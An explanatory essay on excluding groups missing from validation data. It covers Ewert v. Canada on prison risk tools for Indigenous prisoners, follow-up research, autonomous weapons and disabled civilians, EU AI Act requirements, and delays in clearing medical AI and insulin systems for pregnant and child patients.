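Canadian prisons used risk scores that nobody had shown were valid for one group of prisoners. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five assessment tools in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), which the Supreme Court of Canada decided.

| Tool | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised | Psychopathy, and also the risk of reoffending |
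| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Static-99 | Risk of sexual and violent reoffending |
| Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender | Risk of sexual reoffending |

Researchers had developed and tested these tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service used results from some of the tools as one factor in deciding Ewert's security level, whether to recommend parole and whether to allow escorted absences. The tools are psychological and statistical assessments rather than machine-learning models, but they raise the same problem, because an Indigenous prisoner's score doesn't show that the tool was tested mainly on other people.

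The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might not be valid for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no research to check. It had already made a rule of not using some other tools on Indigenous prisoners after studying them. An expert witness for Ewert testified that the five tools were probably culturally biased to some degree, but could not say whether the effect was tolerable or profound.

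The court ruled by seven to two that the service had broken its legal duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. It was enough that the service had good reason to doubt the tools and could have done the research. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools gave wrong results, although a lower court had required this. This matters for any group missing from validation data, because its members rarely have the evidence to prove an error rate. The two dissenting judges thought the law required only accurate records of the scores.

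The Supreme Court said that to keep using the tools, the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to modify the tools' use or stop using them on this group. The trial judge had planned to ban the tools until a study confirmed that they were reliable for Indigenous prisoners, but the Supreme Court did not restore that plan or ban the tools in the meantime. It also rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, partly because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners.

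Lost liberty is irreversible because nobody can give back the time. An official can correct a score, lower a prisoner's security level or release him, but these changes affect only the future. Ewert first complained in April 2000 and won in June 2018, but the ruling did not overturn any past decision about him. The court did not find that the tools had kept him in prison, and he had waived every parole hearing for which he was eligible. A tool that underestimates risk can also cause irreversible harm if it helps to free someone who then kills.

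### What the prison service has done since

Six years after the ruling, the *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) of Canada's prison ombudsman, the Office of the Correctional Investigator, found that the service was still using the tools and had not publicly responded to the judgment. It also found that the service had no validated tool developed by or for Indigenous people and no timetable for one. The service had commissioned a review of existing research and received a proposal for a new tool from Indigenous-led researchers, but it had no concrete plans to act on the proposal.

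The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) describes more progress. The service's own researchers, guided by outside academics, retested the Custody Rating Scale, which helps set a prisoner's first security level, and found it had predictive validity for Indigenous men and women. The service was also developing guidance to help staff consider Indigenous prisoners' social history and setting up an Indigenous advisory circle. However, the Custody Rating Scale was not one of the five tools in Ewert's case, and the ombudsman had asked for independent research.

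The commissioned review, *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (2024), covers 91 studies of 22 tools, with data on 59,693 Indigenous people. Most of the tools predicted reoffending moderately well, often with significant differences between groups. The ombudsman takes the review as clear evidence that the tools work less well for Indigenous people, but its conclusions are more mixed. Two of the tools Ewert challenged, the psychopathy checklist and the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, were among those with the strongest predictions and the smallest differences. Two that the service had developed, which were not part of the case, had the weakest predictions. Some of the studies' authors had helped create tools in the review, which is a reason for caution.

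Later evidence also varies by tool. *Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons* (2025) combined 45 studies of three families of tools, including the psychopathy checklists. The median correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for non-Indigenous people, but results varied widely between studies.

Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* reports that Static-99R, a revised version of Static-99, had an AUROC of 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for White men. Its predicted rates of sexual reoffending matched the actual rates for Indigenous men. The related Static-2002R overestimated their risk and did not reliably separate those who reoffended from those who didn't, although that result came from only 101 Indigenous men. A permanent ban on all such tools would therefore have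 removed some that seem to work, and unrestricted use would leave bad ones in place. Researchers can distinguish the two only by studying the excluded group.

Excluding prisoners from a tool also leaves them to human judgment, which can be worse. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Canada's auditor general described about 20 files in which staff had overridden the Custody Rating Scale and placed Indigenous prisoners in higher-security institutions. The law requires staff to consider these prisoners' social history, but the files contained no evidence that they had.

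### Automated targeting and disabled civilians

Some official bodies have proposed a rule that would exclude everyone from targeting by autonomous weapons. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A complete ban would protect people with unusual bodies or movements without requiring a person or machine to recognize them.

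In *Artificial intelligence and the rights of persons with disabilities*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council, Gerard Quinn, the UN special rapporteur on those rights at the time, questioned whether weapons directed by AI could distinguish combatants from civilians when people with disabilities were involved. For example, a system might mistake a crutch for a rifle or treat a deaf person who does not respond to a warning as hostile.

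Neither warning relies on a confirmed case of an autonomous weapon killing a disabled civilian because it misread an aid or a movement. The nearest evidence is the tests of pedestrian detectors and Treviranus's account of the wheelchair user, none of which involved weapons. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because investigators in a war zone may not be able to tell why a weapon attacked someone.

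### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. For civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and statistically suitable for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that human overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organizations that use a system to follow the provider's instructions, so any scope limits in those instructions would be legally binding.

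These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as assessing the risk of reoffending for law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires a system's data to be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for, so a company that lacks data on children can comply by limiting its product to adults. That is safer than selling it for everyone, but the article does not then require the company to collect data on children. Article 14 lets the human overseer reject an answer, but does not require the model to defer when a person is unlike those in its training data.

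### The cost of exclusion and a duty to collect data

The main objection to excluding people is that it can deny them a useful tool. Automated insulin systems adjust a pump's dose using readings from a glucose sensor. In a trial of 88 pregnant people with type 1 diabetes, those who used the Control-IQ system spent about three more hours a day in the recommended glucose range, according to HCPLive (2026). The FDA cleared an updated version for use in pregnancy in April 2026. Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system available for T1D* reports that a competing system had been approved for pregnancy in Europe since March 2020. That system received US clearance in 2024, but no compatible pump was cleared there.

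Pregnant patients in the United States therefore waited about six years longer than those in Europe for a commercially available automated insulin delivery system cleared for their use. The trial found similar outcomes for mothers and babies with and without Control-IQ, but its 88 participants were too few to rule out a rare but fatal error. The wait may have deprived patients of better glucose control, but it also gave researchers time to test the system on pregnant patients.

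Exclusion can also perpetuate itself, because a system that is never used on a group produces no records about that group. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that only seven companies (1.9% of the total) had applied to extend an AI device's label to children after first developing the device for adults or without specifying an age. The FDA requires a new submission for a major change in intended use, and a company may expect little profit from submitting one for a small group.

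Exclusion can be combined with a duty to collect data. Lee and colleagues suggest that hospitals without enough local data on a group could restrict a model's use while they collect more, or rely on evidence from several other sites. They warn against treating a lack of evidence as proof that the model works equally well for everyone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose restricting a model when its errors in a subgroup exceed a preset limit, then investigating and revalidating it. They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that such governance reduces harm to patients.

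The Canadian case suggests that a duty to do research is weak if the institution can keep using the tool in the meantime. The prison service lost nothing by delaying, while Indigenous prisoners bore the risk of inaccurate scores. Under the trial judge's plan, the service would have had to stop using the tools on those prisoners until it did the research, which would have given it a reason to hurry.

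That incentive is weaker for a company that sells a medical device, because it loses few sales by excluding a small group. A regulator could instead approve the device for the main population on condition that the company tests it in the background on the excluded group by a deadline.

Even a well-funded study of the rarest groups may never find the thousands of cases needed to rule out a rare lethal error. These groups could then be excluded permanently, and they would also face the longer waits that deferral can bring. A regulator that excludes such a group would need to check that its members can reach a competent doctor, because the rule does not provide one.
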